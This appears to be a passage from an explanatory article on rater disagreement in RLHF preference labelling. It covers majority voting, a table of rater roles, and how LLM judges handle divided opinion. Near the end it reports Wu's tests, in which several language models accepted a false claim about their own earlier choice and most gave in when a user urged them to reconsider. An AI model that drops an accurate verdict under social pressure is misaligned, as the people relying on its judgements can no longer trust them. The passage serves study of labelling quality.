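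This approach preserves raters' mistakes as accurately as their preferences. If 70% of raters choose the dangerous answer about rice, reward models with 70% of the weight will also favour it. Halpern and colleagues show how to remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, but that would not help when the population is wrong.

### Who decides whether a label is wrong?

These remedies suit different kinds of question. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend removing disagreement when the answer is directly observable, such as how often a name appears in a document, and keeping it when a judgement depends on personal experience or belief, such as whether a remark is sexist. They describe a study that defined television violence so strictly that its raters agreed well, but it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in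 the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a judgement few viewers would share.

Whether a label is wrong depends on why the company is asking the question as well as on the question's subject. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three roles for raters: they can extend the designers' judgement, provide independent evidence, or act as an authority whose decision counts because of whom they represent. The table has four rows because it separates evidence about facts from evidence about what the public prefers.

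| Role | When a label is wrong | How to choose and check raters | Effect of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | The designers would have chosen differently | Test agreement with the designers | Removes random departures from their standard |
| Evidence about facts | The chosen answer is false | Look for relevant knowledge and agreement | Removes independent mistakes |
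| Evidence about public preferences | It misreports what people prefer | Recruit a representative group | Hides how divided people are |
| Authority | The rater misunderstood or misclicked, but no outside answer exists | Select people at random or representatively | Can be a fair way to decide |

In OpenAI's summary project, raters were meant to apply the researchers' judgement to more summaries, so the estimated 17% of labels that dissented were errors by definition. If the company had wanted to know what Reddit users like, those labels would have been evidence of differing tastes, which a majority vote would have discarded. If the raters had had the authority to decide which summaries were better, the dissenting labels would have been valid votes for the losing side.

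Contract raters, as companies now hire them, can hardly claim the third role, which is the authority to decide. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that a lone rater has no such authority, and that a group has it only if the group is representative and the company has agreed to let it decide. Companies instead select raters for their degrees, fluency or agreement with researchers, and overrule them when they disagree.

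Mixing raters' roles also causes errors. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to favour responses that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whether they should apply OpenAI's standards, the public's or their own. If raters chose different standards, the average of their labels would match none of those standards. A company might also correct raters towards its own view while presenting its model as reflecting independent human judgement, which would make the company look less responsible for the result than it is.

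The paper therefore recommends dividing a judgement into parts. For the question about rice, people with relevant knowledge could judge whether the advice is safe, and a representative group of users could judge how long the answer should be. Contract raters would then need separate instructions and checks for each part.

### What LLM judges fix and what they inherit

LLM judges cost far less than human raters and can apply one written standard to millions of responses without fatigue. They remove some random error, but running the same judge three times won't correct a mistake it makes consistently.

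LLM judges also handle divided opinion badly. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an LLM judge named a winner about as often when raters were divided (73.8% of MultiPref comparisons) as when they agreed (73.1%). When people disagreed about whether a model should refuse a request, the judge favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A company that trained a model on these verdicts would adopt a policy on refusals without having chosen it.

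Wu tested whether 15 language models would stand by their choices. When told calmly that they had chosen the other response, nine almost always noticed that this was false, while the other six accepted it in 4–33% of cases. When a user urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. A judge that labels each pair in a separate conversation would not face that pressure, so the result matters more when judges discuss their verdicts with people or other models.

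Automated labelling can also fail because of ordinary bugs. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-generated ratings. People found it only months after release, by reading the data, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.
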